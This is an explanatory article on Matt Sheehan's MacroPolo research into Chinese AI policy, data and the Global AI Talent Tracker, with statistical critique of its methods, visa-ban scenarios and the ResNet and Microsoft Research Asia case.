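# Matt Sheehan's Research on Chinese AI and AI Talent at MacroPolo, 2018 to 2021

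## What was Sheehan trying to find out at MacroPolo?

Matt Sheehan is a researcher and former journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) in China. He lived and worked there from 2010 to 2016, partly as the first China correspondent of the World Post, an online news publication. He then became a fellow at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank in Chicago, where he led research on Chinese technology and published a book on ties between China and California, *The Transpacific Experiment* (2019). By October 2021 he had joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy institute in Washington. According to his page, *About Matt*, he is now a senior fellow there.

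MacroPolo opened on June 29, 2017, with Sheehan on a team of seven. In the launch letter, which the speakers' bureau WWSG reposted as *Introducing MacroPolo* (2017), Paulson Institute vice chairman Evan Feigenbaum wrote that the aim was to "decode China's economic arrival". The first products included an interactive timeline of Chinese economic reforms and a database of Chinese firms that might invest in the United States. On its third anniversary, MacroPolo still listed databases, maps and indices first among its products. The staff were also wary of talk about a technology race, and MacroPolo warned in its description of itself that a fixation on competition "can lead to more hype than reality".

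Damien Ma founded MacroPolo and led it from 2017 to 2025, according to Gavekal's *Damien Ma*. The think tank published an essay on nuclear fusion as late as January 28, 2025, but by March it had posted a notice that it had closed after eight years.

### The 2017 plan and the American alarm

Three weeks after MacroPolo opened, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the plan's three-step goals available in English. China would draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The targets for the size of the core AI industry at those dates were 150 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion yuan. The State Council also acknowledged that China lacked major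 original results in basic theory and core algorithms and was behind in high-end chips.

American readers mostly noticed the dates. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told a Washington audience that November that he had read the plan and found it simple. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said that under the plan China would catch up by 2020 and be better than the United States by 2025, and that "by 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI". He compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked Washington into founding NASA. The plan's actual goal for 2025 was more modest than his summary, covering only some technologies and applications. When someone in the audience asked for his own forecast, he said he expected the American lead to last about five years,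 by the end of which China might have caught up.

Sheehan set out to gather data that could be used to check forecasts like these, because little existed. He later recalled, in Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan* (2021), that the plan had caused a lot of concern in Washington while there was little data on where the two countries stood. He had made the point more sharply in MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), which described the debate as "long on bombast and short on data".

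Sheehan studied the things that go into AI, such as training data, research talent and semiconductors, instead of asking who was ahead. Each of these can be compared separately, sometimes with numbers. MacroPolo's first big attempt at this was a set of interactive pages called ChinAI, which is unrelated to Jeffrey Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* from about the same time. MacroPolo's *Intro* to the project listed four "building blocks" and explained them with a rocket analogy, in which data was the fuel, talent was the rocket scientists, companies built and sold the rockets, and government policy was the environment the rockets flew in.

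The answers were mixed. China had unusually detailed data on each of its users, but from a less varied population. Its laboratories lagged far behind American ones in the best research, although people educated in China were active in the elite American laboratories. This last point became the subject of the Global AI Talent Tracker, MacroPolo's best-known AI project. The first version did not cover chips. MacroPolo's *What's Next* said chips would be added as a fifth block, and noted how dependent the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE had proved to be on American suppliers when Washington briefly cut it off in 2018. In 2019, MacroPolo's *Chip on the Shoulder* reported that China still bought 90% of its chips from foreign companies, spending about $200 billion a year.

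Dividing AI into blocks like this makes it much harder to declare a winner from one impressive number. But it doesn't show how to weigh the blocks against each other, so a reader who learns that China leads in one kind of data and trails in chips still doesn't know how much the lead in data matters compared with the lag in chips.

### The plan as a wish list

Sheehan addressed the policy block in February 2018, in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works*. Many observers had likened the AI plan to China's high-speed railways, a comparison he thought misleading. Central officials had designed the rail network and state-owned companies had largely built it, with 13,670 miles of track laid in a decade for around $360 billion. Private technology companies and, to a lesser extent, universities were driving AI, so a ministry could not build it the way it built railways.

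Sheehan read the plan as a "wish list". The strategic objectives that had alarmed Americans took up 530 words in English, while the section on "focus tasks" took up 6,704. That section named hundreds of things the government wanted someone to make, from maritime robots and brain-inspired chips to smart fisheries. Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, had called it a Santa's list that gave little insight into how to achieve the items other than by spending money. Sheehan agreed with the description but thought Creemers underrated the plan's effect.

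In Sheehan's account, local officials acted on the State Council's endorsement of AI to advance their careers. The Communist Party evaluates mayors, university presidents and police chiefs, and promotes some of them, so after such a public endorsement, an official who wanted to stand out had a reason to pick something from the list and do it locally. Officials used subsidies, public purchasing and demonstration projects. A district branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software that tracks people across security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in. The central government had not ordered these particular projects, but together they gave AI companies customers and more training data.

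The promotion incentive is the weakest part of Sheehan's argument. He said that the criteria for evaluating officials are not public, so he was inferring their motive from their behaviour. He also allowed for exceptions, since the push for domestic chips and the military programmes were much more top-down. He expected waste and corruption, probably worth tens of billions of dollars.

Sheehan was fairly optimistic that China's AI plan would meet its economic goals, since in many fields the technology already worked and public money could speed up its adoption. He was much less sure that it would produce scientific breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, had come from a handful of researchers in a neglected corner of the field, and one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, had left the United States for Canada partly in protest at military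 funding. The early local projects were consistent with Sheehan's view. *The Plan*, MacroPolo's ChinAI page on the subject, described them as heavily weighted towards applications over basic research, though it covered only a selection of projects.

Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, agreed that the plan was not a central command, and added that local governments had started before Beijing did. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, cites a count of 20 AI plans from 14 provinces in 2015 and 2016, before the national plan. In his view, many of the later provincial plans were old ones with a new label, which let officials collect central support for things they already meant to do. The count uses a loose definition of AI (Zeng's leading example, from Guangdong, is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing"). It is still a problem for the 2018 essay, because if the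 mayors were already moving, a list of their projects can't show how much the signal from Beijing added.

The funding figures raise the same difficulty. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the plan as a catalyst that redirected an existing system of government venture funds towards AI. It also reports that Chinese start-ups' share of global AI equity funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. But the plan only came out in the second half of July 2017, so it can hardly account for the whole increase.

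Sheehan returned to the question in September 2025, just after Beijing issued a successor to the 2017 plan, the "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he reprinted his 2018 list of local projects and gave the mechanism a better name, "call-and-response". He accepted that no one can fully separate a policy's effect from existing momentum. But he had watched the 2017 plan being carried out and talked to entrepreneurs, investors and students at the time, and he believed it had a "real material impact", leading to a surge of start-ups and a much larger research base. This is the judgement of a well-placed observer, and there is little better evidence on the point.

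He doubted that the same approach would work again. Local governments had lost much of their income from land sales, and he cited figures from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that put fiscal revenue at about 25% of GDP in 2015 and a projected 19% in 2025. Private investors were also unhappy after years of erratic regulation. Investment in Chinese AI companies fell from a peak of about $25 billion across 974 deals in 2021 to $8.6 billion across 510 deals in 2024.

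He also considered the case for optimism, which was that the richest cities, where most AI firms are, still had money, and that investors might come back now that the state had plainly embraced the industry. But he leaned towards the pessimists. He had also come to see China's technology boom of the 2010s as at least as much a product of the wider economic boom as a cause of it. This substantially revised the 2018 essay, which explained why officials would want to spend but assumed that they had the money to do so.

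### Five kinds of advantage in data

The other block Sheehan examined closely was data. In *Much Ado About Data*, which MacroPolo published in July 2019, he compared data to labour. A country with many workers may still lack the right skills among them, or be unable to move them to where they are needed. He was answering the common claim that China would win at AI because 1.4 billion people with smartphones produce more data than anyone else. He proposed comparing data by quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access.

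Sheehan rated China and the United States as tied on quantity of data, supposedly China's main advantage, according to the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* Chinese companies could grow very fast at home but had few users abroad. WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app, had 1.1 billion users, compared with Facebook's 2.3 billion.

China led on depth, meaning how many sides of one person's life the data captures. City dwellers there ordered meals, booked appointments and unlocked shared bicycles through their phones, and a company such as Tencent could see all of it. American companies knew more about what people searched for and liked online than about what they did offline. The ChinAI site had already shown this with a mock-up of a WeChat wallet in MacroPolo's *The Data*, where a visitor could click on each button, from food delivery to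 small loans, and see what data that service gathered about a single user.

China's other lead was in access to data from public spaces. City governments shared camera feeds with firms like Alibaba to manage traffic, and police worked with facial-recognition start-ups, partly to track the Uighur minority. Some American cities, meanwhile, were banning facial recognition. Sheehan cautioned that many of the Chinese cameras had no AI attached, and that those with AI often could not store their data or combine it with other data.

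The United States had higher-quality data, because its records were more accurate and more of them were machine-readable. A model trained to predict smog from false pollution figures will learn false patterns, and a model can't learn from handwritten diagnoses that a computer can't read. American data was also more diverse, because Google and Facebook drew users from nearly everywhere. A system trained on a billion Chinese faces may do badly in Ethiopia or Norway. But China's users ranged from rich Shanghai residents to poor farmers in Guizhou, which might help its companies in other developing markets.

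Sheehan called the ratings a "relatively subjective" snapshot and asked readers for ways to measure each dimension. He had no scoring rule, so another analyst could have reached a different tally from the same facts. His main point does not depend on the tally. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese digital policy at the think tank New America, made much the same point to the *South China Morning Post*, saying that having the most data is not the most important factor. She also worried that the myth of a Chinese data advantage gave Americans an argument against privacy laws.

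Sheehan ended the essay by guessing that user data could become less important, relative to advanced chips and research talent, if methods like those behind AlphaGo Zero spread. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward.

Sheehan was largely right about user data and chips. The leading systems are now large language models, which learn mainly from huge amounts of text. Shopping records and street-camera footage, the two kinds of data China had most of, contribute little to them. Singer and Sheehan write that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment. At that point, Beijing feared losing access to the advanced processors that are crucial for training large models,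 after the United States restricted their export in October 2022. The damage proved modest, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Reinforcement learning has also spread. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1, its breakthrough model of early 2025, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

Data in general still matters, but companies now compete for a different sort. In his 2025 essay, Sheehan thought that one of the new plan's more important effects might be to encourage Chinese judges to let AI developers train on copyrighted works. He compared this with the $1.5 billion that the American company Anthropic had just agreed to pay in a copyright case. He also thought high-quality public datasets could play a role, and that China's new National Data Administration could help create them.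 Beijing classes data as a factor of production alongside land, labour, capital and technology, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) explains.

### From capability to governance

All of this research was about capability and competition, not AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control. MacroPolo announced a future ChinAI section on safety, which was to cover Chinese opinions on existential risk and the danger that rivalry with the United States would hasten the release of unsafe systems. But the essays on the plan and on data do not discuss those questions, apart from some concern about surveillance. The 2018 essay does not mention that the State Council's plan also called for AI laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing security risks by 2025.

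Sheehan named Chinese AI governance as a main focus only when he joined the Carnegie Endowment. In the October 2021 profile, he listed his two subjects as American competitiveness and China's emerging rules for AI. He told Carnegie readers that Americans had lost years by refusing to take Chinese technology seriously, and that he feared they were now making the same mistake about Chinese regulation.

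## How was the Global AI Talent Tracker built, and what did it find?

Talent was the easiest of MacroPolo's building blocks to measure because leading AI researchers publish much of their work under their own names. MacroPolo's staff took author lists from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS), a large and selective annual machine-learning conference, and looked up where each person had studied and where they worked. The Global AI Talent Tracker of June 2020 grew out of several smaller counts.

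### The early counts

MacroPolo's *The Talent*, a page of the ChinAI site, objected that most maps of AI talent ignored differences in researchers' skill. The staff ranked universities by their papers at top AI conferences and followed the careers of some Microsoft-funded doctoral students. They also identified elite researchers, defined as authors whose papers NeurIPS had chosen for oral presentation (about 1% of submissions). Jeffrey Ding made a similar count for the 2017 conference and, as MacroPolo later reported, found that 14% of these authors were of Chinese origin but only 1% worked at Chinese institutions.

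In MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* (2019), Sheehan's colleague Joy Dantong Ma studied the 113 researchers who wrote the 30 papers chosen for oral presentation at NeurIPS 2018. The conference had accepted 1,011 of more than 4,800 papers. Of the 113 researchers, 68 worked at American institutions, four times as many as in Canada, which came second. But only 29% of the 113 had earned their first degree in the United States. Ten were from China, of whom nine were already in the United States and one was about to start graduate school there. Five of the ten had finished their graduate degrees, and all five had stayed in the country.

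Ten people are too few to support a general claim, so in July 2019 Ma turned to all 15,616 authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS over a decade. In MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, she estimated from a sample that about 2,788 of them had first degrees from China. The yearly number had grown from around 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018. She estimated that 2,054 of the 2,788, about three-quarters, worked outside China, mostly in the United States. The margin of error on that figure was 19%, so the share abroad could have been from about 60% to 88%.

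Between Ma's two articles, Sheehan published his own six-chart study of the 2018 conference. He picked out the 1,087 of its 3,824 authors who had Chinese surnames and researched a random 69 of them. From that sample, he estimated that 955 authors, a quarter of the total, were of Chinese origin. American institutions employed 59% of them and Chinese institutions 33%. Chinese-origin researchers were thus much more common among NeurIPS authors overall than among the elite ones, and a far larger share of those in the wider group worked for Chinese institutions.

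MacroPolo gave a margin of error of 7.8 points for this sample. That is about right for the finding that 88% of people with Chinese surnames were of Chinese origin, but too small for the 59% figure, which is based on only about 60 people and has a margin of about 12 points by the usual formula. Sheehan also estimated a stay rate of 78%, the share of Chinese-origin researchers who remained to work in the United States after graduate school there. That estimate was based on only 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed. He reported both counts in his notes, with a margin of error of 22 points.

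### From 1,428 papers to 675 people

For the tracker, Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee, his co-author according to the Paulson Institute's launch announcement (2020), dropped the surname filter and sampled authors regardless of nationality. They used the December 2019 NeurIPS conference, to which 15,920 researchers had submitted 6,614 papers. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers, or 21.6%, according to MacroPolo's 2023 update, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Sheehan and Banerjee drew a sample of 675 authors from the accepted papers. They recorded where each person had taken their first degree, where they had gone to graduate school and where they were working or studying at the time.

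The tracker used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for country of origin. A researcher with a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing therefore counts as Chinese even after becoming an American citizen, and someone born in Shanghai who went to college in Ohio counts as American. This proxy is common in such research but inexact. In *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that it could misclassify up to 20% of people in one sample of AI talent. For *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) asked 254 people with AI doctorates from American universities where they were born and where they took their first degree. They found that 112 had been born outside the United States but only 97 had taken their first degree abroad. If the same pattern holds among NeurIPS authors, the tracker somewhat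 understates how many American researchers are immigrants.

MacroPolo called the researchers it tracked "top-tier", meaning roughly the top 20% of the field. The 20% comes from the NeurIPS acceptance rate, so strictly it describes papers rather than people. Researchers who never submit to NeurIPS are left out of the comparison, however good their work. This matters most for people in industry who build products and publish little. The blog post *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021) argued that conference papers probably miss much of the best work at Chinese technology companies.

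MacroPolo's launch essay referred readers to a separate methodology page for details of the sampling, but that page no longer seems to be available. Two accounts from the time disagree about how MacroPolo drew the sample. *Global AI Talent Flows* says MacroPolo randomly chose a subset of papers and sampled their authors. *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says MacroPolo chose individual authors at random.

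The difference affects how far to trust the percentages. Suppose first that Sheehan and Banerjee picked individuals. The 95% margin of error on a share of 29%, which is the tracker's figure for researchers of Chinese origin, is then

1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 675) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4 points either way. The true share would probably lie between 26% and 32%.

If they picked whole papers, the margin of error is wider, because co-authors tend to be alike. A paper from a Beijing laboratory may add four Chinese graduates to the sample, which provides less information than four people drawn separately. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of authors per paper and ρ measures how alike co-authors are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). Papers at the 2018 conference had about four authors each. With an illustrative ρ of 0.3, the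 variance almost doubles and the margin grows from 3.4 to 4.7 points. The main findings would still hold, but differences of two or three points would be meaningless.

It is also unclear how the tracker weighted authors. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a later set of pages, ranks institutions by a "fractional count" of authors, a method that normally splits the credit for a paper among its co-authors. If some of the 2020 percentages used this method and others counted each author as one, they would differ slightly even with the same data.

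### Where the researchers came from and where they went

Sheehan published the results in MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). American institutions employed 59% of the top tier, compared with 10.6% for Chinese institutions and 10.2% for European ones. These figures include graduate students, who count as working at their university.

The ranking by origin was different. China had educated 29% of the researchers and the United States 20%. China Banking News reported at the time that Europe had educated 18%, India 8% and Canada 5%. China's nine-point lead over the United States is larger than sampling error can easily explain, since the margin of error on the gap is about five points, or about seven with the allowance for whole papers.

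Most of the Chinese-origin researchers had left China; about 56% were in the United States and 34% were in China. Of those who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88% had stayed to work there and 10% had gone back to China. Only one in ten American graduates worked abroad. Across all countries, 53% of top-tier researchers worked outside the country where they had earned their first degree, and China and India supplied over half of that group.

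The stay rate is the figure most open to doubt, because the tracker only includes people who were still publishing at NeurIPS in 2019. A Chinese researcher who went home to run a product team and stopped writing papers would be missing from the data, which would push the rate up. The best check is a study that starts from graduates instead of conference authors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), using career data on about 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities. It found stay rates above 90% for Chinese graduates, and CSET has also highlighted a figure of 91% five years after graduation. The two methods gave nearly the same answer, which is good evidence that the rate was high, at least for people who had graduated by the late 2010s.

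### Headquarters or location

The tracker assigned researchers to countries in two ways. For the American pool, Sheehan used the location of the employer's headquarters, so a scientist at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counted as American. For the chart of where Chinese-origin researchers had ended up, he used where they lived, so the same scientist counted as being in China.

Both methods are reasonable. Counting by headquarters shows which country's companies and universities can direct the research, while counting by location shows which government the researchers live under, which is what matters for visas. Counting by headquarters raises the American share and lowers the shares of countries that host American laboratories. Europe's share falls considerably because, as MacroPolo noted, most of its top researchers outside universities work for American companies, for example at Google's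 DeepMind in London.

Sheehan returned to the 2019 data in 2025, and some of the numbers had changed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports 37% of Chinese-origin researchers at Chinese institutions, while the 2020 essay reported 34% in China, a difference of about six people out of roughly 196. A switch from counting by location to counting by headquarters does not obviously explain the increase, because it should move people like the Microsoft scientist out of the Chinese group and lower the figure. Hong Kong may explain part of the difference, since Sheehan's 2019 study counted its institutions as Chinese, but that is a guess.

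The other mismatches are about as small. The Chinese-origin share of the American pool is 29% in the 2020 essay and 27% in the 2025 article. The article's headcount of exactly 100 people works out to 25%. The 2023 update implies that 55% of researchers worked abroad in 2019, rather than 53%. It's best to treat all the tracker's percentages as accurate to within a few points.

### What if the visas went away?

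The tracker came out while Washington was debating restrictions on foreign students. One proposal would have suspended Optional Practical Training, a programme that lets foreign graduates work in the United States for one to three years. Another would have barred Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. Sheehan used the data to work out what three kinds of ban would do, assuming that everyone affected returned to their country of origin.

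Cancelling the visas of all foreign students would remove more than 60% of the top-tier AI students in the United States and nearly 20% of its whole research pool. Cancelling only Chinese students' visas would remove 32% of the top-tier students and more than triple the number in China.

That tripling is based on small groups. The percentages imply that students made up a little under a third of the American pool, or about 125 people in the sample, of whom about 40 were Chinese. Adding 40 would triple the number of students in China only if fewer than about 20 were already there. The same arithmetic suggests that the 88% stay rate is based on 80 people or fewer, which gives it a margin of error of at least seven percentage points.

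In Sheehan's third and most extreme case, every Chinese-origin researcher in the United States would be forced to leave, including those with settled careers. The American pool would shrink by 29%. Since American institutions held 59% of the world's top tier, they would lose 17 points (0.29 × 59), leaving about 42%. China would gain those 17 points, rising from 11% to 28%. The American lead would fall from 48 points to 14, a cut of 71%. If the 27% from the 2025 article is used instead of 29%, the cut is 66%. Sheehan described the cut as "two-thirds", which is a fair approximation of either figure.

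The United States loses the researchers who leave wherever they go next, but China gains only if they return home.

| Where the departing researchers go | US share | China share | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one leaves (2019) | 59% | 11% | 48 points |
| All go to China | 42% | 28% | 14 points |
| Half go to China, half elsewhere | 42% | 19% | 23 points |
| None go to China | 42% | 11% | 31 points |

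About half of the reduction in the American lead comes from the departures alone, and the other half comes from assuming that everyone who leaves goes to China.

Survey evidence suggests it would not. In the autumn of 2019, Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or a similar conference, about 17% of those they contacted. They asked which countries each person had more than a 25% chance of moving to within three years. Among respondents with undergraduate degrees from China, 53% named China. Among all respondents who did not already live in the country concerned, the most popular destinations were the United States (58%), Britain (35%) and Canada (28%).

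Aiken and colleagues found more openness to returning over a longer period. Of the 21 China-born people in their survey, 71% saw some likelihood of going back at some point in their career. But the group is small, and "some likelihood" is a weak commitment. CSET's career data suggest that returning is less common, since fewer than 20% of the AI graduates who left the United States went to China. That figure covers graduates of every nationality, though, so it can't show where Chinese graduates would go.

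None of these people faced expulsion when they chose where to work. If the United States were closed to them, more would presumably pick China than the surveys suggest, and other rich countries would compete for the rest. The middle rows of the table seem to give the most likely range. The assumption looks even weaker for India, because nearly all the Indian-origin researchers in the 2019 data had gone abroad to work, which suggests there were few comparable jobs at home.

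### The case for more immigration

In the launch announcement, Sheehan warned that the American advantage "will disappear if the US begins closing its doors" to foreign researchers, including those from China. His figures support a weaker claim about China alone, since the United States would still lead by 42 to 28 in the worst case. The United States would lose its lead only if its researchers from India, Europe and elsewhere left too. If everyone in the sample returned to their country of origin, China would have 29% of the top tier and the United States 20%.

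In 2019, before the tracker came out, MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* covered Ma's study of the brain drain. After the tracker's release, the Trump administration suspended new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, and the news article *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline* used MacroPolo's data to argue that the suspension would badly damage American innovation. Academics, including Zwetsloot and colleagues, also cited the tracker within a year.

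Its effect on government is harder to trace. The closest official parallel is the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body that Congress created to advise on keeping the American lead in AI. The commissioners called for permanent residence (green cards) for everyone who earns a doctorate in science or engineering in the United States, new visas for entrepreneurs, and twice as many employment-based green cards.

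Sheehan welcomed the report in March 2021 in MacroPolo's *American Leadership on AI Requires a Partisan Cease Fire*, which didn't mention the tracker. He thought talent was the most important part of AI leadership and that the United States didn't have the decades it would need to train a fully home-grown workforce. He therefore thought it had to admit more skilled immigrants from other countries, "including China".

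The surveys partly support this argument. Aiken and colleagues found that 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States had significant difficulties with the immigration system, and over three-quarters of those said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. But easier visas would not keep everyone, since about half of the graduates who had already left gave family reasons.

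Sheehan's two essays leave out the main argument for restrictions, that some researchers might pass sensitive technology to the Chinese state. The tracker has no data on that risk, so it can show what talent would be lost under a ban but not whether the loss would be justified. CSET, which also favoured more immigration, did address the risk. It proposed measures such as better coordination between agencies and with allies, and closer attention to foreign talent-recruitment programmes, instead of broad bans.

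Sheehan worried about Congress. He thought the president could fairly easily set up the commission's proposed technology council by executive order, but that immigration would be much harder. He hoped the two parties might agree to treat skilled technology workers separately from the wider fight over immigration, though he called that a long shot.

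## What did he conclude about American and Chinese technology ties?

Sheehan favoured continued contact with China, but was reluctant to say whether the contact so far had been good for the United States overall. The tracker showed where researchers worked, but not who profited from their discoveries. He had examined that question eight months earlier in MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), which followed a single discovery from an American company's laboratory in Beijing and the four people who made it. His book *The Transpacific Experiment*, published that August, covered a much wider set of ties, from film studios to house prices.

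### The ResNet paper

Sheehan reported that the 2015 paper *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, usually known as ResNet, received 25,256 citations between 2014 and July 2019, more than any other paper in any academic field.

The paper dealt with a problem in neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI. These networks pass their input through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. More layers should allow a network to recognise more complicated patterns, but networks with very many layers were hard to train. The ResNet team found that an ordinary network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images used to train it. This was odd because the extra layers could in principle have passed their input along unchanged and done no harm.

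The team's solution was to make passing the input along the default. If x is the input to a group of layers, an ordinary network has to learn the whole of the desired output, H(x). In ResNet, the layers learn only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and a shortcut adds the original input back:

output = F(x) + x

Layers that add nothing useful can keep F(x) close to zero, so extra depth does much less harm. The team trained a network with 152 layers. *Kaiming He 何恺明*, by the lead author, lists five first places in the main image-recognition competitions of 2015. DeepMind used the technique in AlphaGo Zero two years later, and nearly all generative AI models now use it, including those behind ChatGPT.

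Sheehan cautioned that the citations did not make the authors the four most important AI researchers of the period. They had made one critical addition to a method already in wide use, so other researchers could easily copy it.

The authors were Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, all working or interning at Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), Microsoft's Beijing lab. They had studied only in mainland China and Hong Kong, and as far as Sheehan could tell, none had lived anywhere else. The tracker would have counted all four as American by company headquarters and as Chinese by workplace location.

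Microsoft had opened the lab in 1998, next to Tsinghua University. Its researchers contributed to Windows, Xbox graphics and software for typing Chinese characters. The lab also trained many of the people who later ran China's technology industry. By 2019, its alumni included Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and the founders of several AI start-ups worth over $1 billion. Chinese journalists compared it to the Whampoa Academy, which had produced commanders for both the Nationalists and the Communists. Some of the training was formal, and the University of Science and Technology of China's profile *Shaoqing Ren* lists the lab alongside the university under his doctorate.

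### Who gained

Sheehan thought that ResNet had benefited the whole field, including people who used it for harmful purposes. Any head start it gave Microsoft was probably short, because the team published the paper right after winning the 2015 ImageNet contest and competitors quickly adopted the method. He thought the company benefited more from the paper's effect on the lab's standing among computer science graduates it might later hire.

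All four authors had left MSRA by the time he wrote. Facebook got "the biggest prize" when Kaiming He joined its AI lab in California in 2016. Sun and Zhang went to Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company. The US government had just restricted American exports to Megvii by adding it to the entity list for its part in surveillance in Xinjiang. Because the Chinese surveillance apparatus buys Megvii's products, Sheehan counted it among those that gained. Ren and two other MSRA alumni co-founded Momenta, a self-driving start-up in Beijing.

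On this evidence, the lab's location had little effect on who could use the idea, since anyone could read the paper. It had more effect on where the researchers later worked, because three of the four took their skills to Chinese companies.

Their later careers fit the same pattern. Kaiming He, the lead author, stayed in the United States. In 2024 he left Facebook for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he now has tenure, and he also works part-time for Google DeepMind. Sun was still Megvii's chief scientist when he died suddenly at 45, as Xu (2022) reported in *Chief Scientist at Chinese AI Unicorn Megvii Dies of Sudden Illness*. Zhang and Ren work in China, in some of the newest parts of the field. Gasgoo's *Personnel Changes* names Zhang as chief scientist of StepFun, a Chinese start-up that builds large language models. Ren moved to the electric carmaker NIO in 2020 and became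 a professor at his old university in 2025. By August 2026 he had also founded a company to build AI for robots and other machines, valued at over $1 billion, according to 李 (2026), in *蔚来智驾负责人任少卿创立具身智能公司，蔚来将战略投资*.

### If there had been no lab

Sheehan thought it was clear that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never founded its MSRA lab.

The alumni list supports this but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show what these people would have done otherwise. Some would presumably have gone to graduate school in America, and if they had behaved like the researchers in the tracker, most would have stayed. That would have set China back further and given American laboratories more researchers. Others might have started similar companies a few years later. In any case, American officials had no reason to think about this in 1998, when AI was primitive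 and they saw China as a technological backwater.

In his other scenario, Washington forced Microsoft to close the lab in 2012. Kaiming He and Sun had already worked together for three years, and might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and published ResNet there. Sun might then have stayed with American companies. But they could also have gone to Baidu, which founded its Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, or to a Chinese university, and would probably still have published. In Sheehan's worst case, they would have joined a government or military laboratory that did not share the result.

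The worst case seems the least likely, since the three authors who stayed in China all chose private companies. Sheehan also left out how closure would have affected the younger authors. Ren had only started his doctorate in September 2011, and Microsoft would have had less reason to move a student to Seattle than an established researcher. A closure in 2012 could easily have kept the team from forming, in which case someone else would have had to find the method later.

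A recent transfer offer gives some evidence of how many of the staff would have moved. The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window*, a Reuters story from 2026, reports that in 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and companies, where they could do top-level research and stay near their families. After a forced closure today, much of the staff would therefore probably go to Chinese employers. The figure is a poor guide to 2012, though, because Chinese companies had far fewer good research jobs then.

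Sheehan reached no verdict, because closing the lab could have helped either country, depending on where a few people went. He asked for more detailed data on why researchers move and a better understanding of how different Chinese institutions do research, hoping these would lead to policies that "rely more on the scalpel than the hammer". The tracker supplied some of that data. But he didn't say what such policies would restrict, and one extremely famous paper can't show who gained from the lab's ordinary work.

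### The security case against the lab

Critics of MSRA pointed to reports from earlier in 2019 that its researchers had written papers with colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs. According to The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the papers covered new ways of analysing human faces, which the state could use to track its citizens. Megvii had also reportedly trained its facial-recognition software on a public Microsoft database. Sheehan's essay mentions neither the joint papers nor the database.

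Former American officials described broader worries to *The Dispatch*. Roger Cressey, who had worked on the National Security Council, asked how Microsoft could refuse a request from the Chinese government. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, argued that American companies were giving away their country's advantage in innovation by helping China develop AI. Microsoft replied that it fully complied with American law, including export controls and sanctions. There is no full public list of what Microsoft has shared with Chinese organisations, so outsiders can't check much of this.

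A narrow rule against working with scientists from the Chinese military could deal with the military papers. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China*, analysts agreed that Americans should avoid such work, but thought that most joint research had no specialised military use. Closing the lab would not have kept a public database away from Megvii, though publishing less might have.

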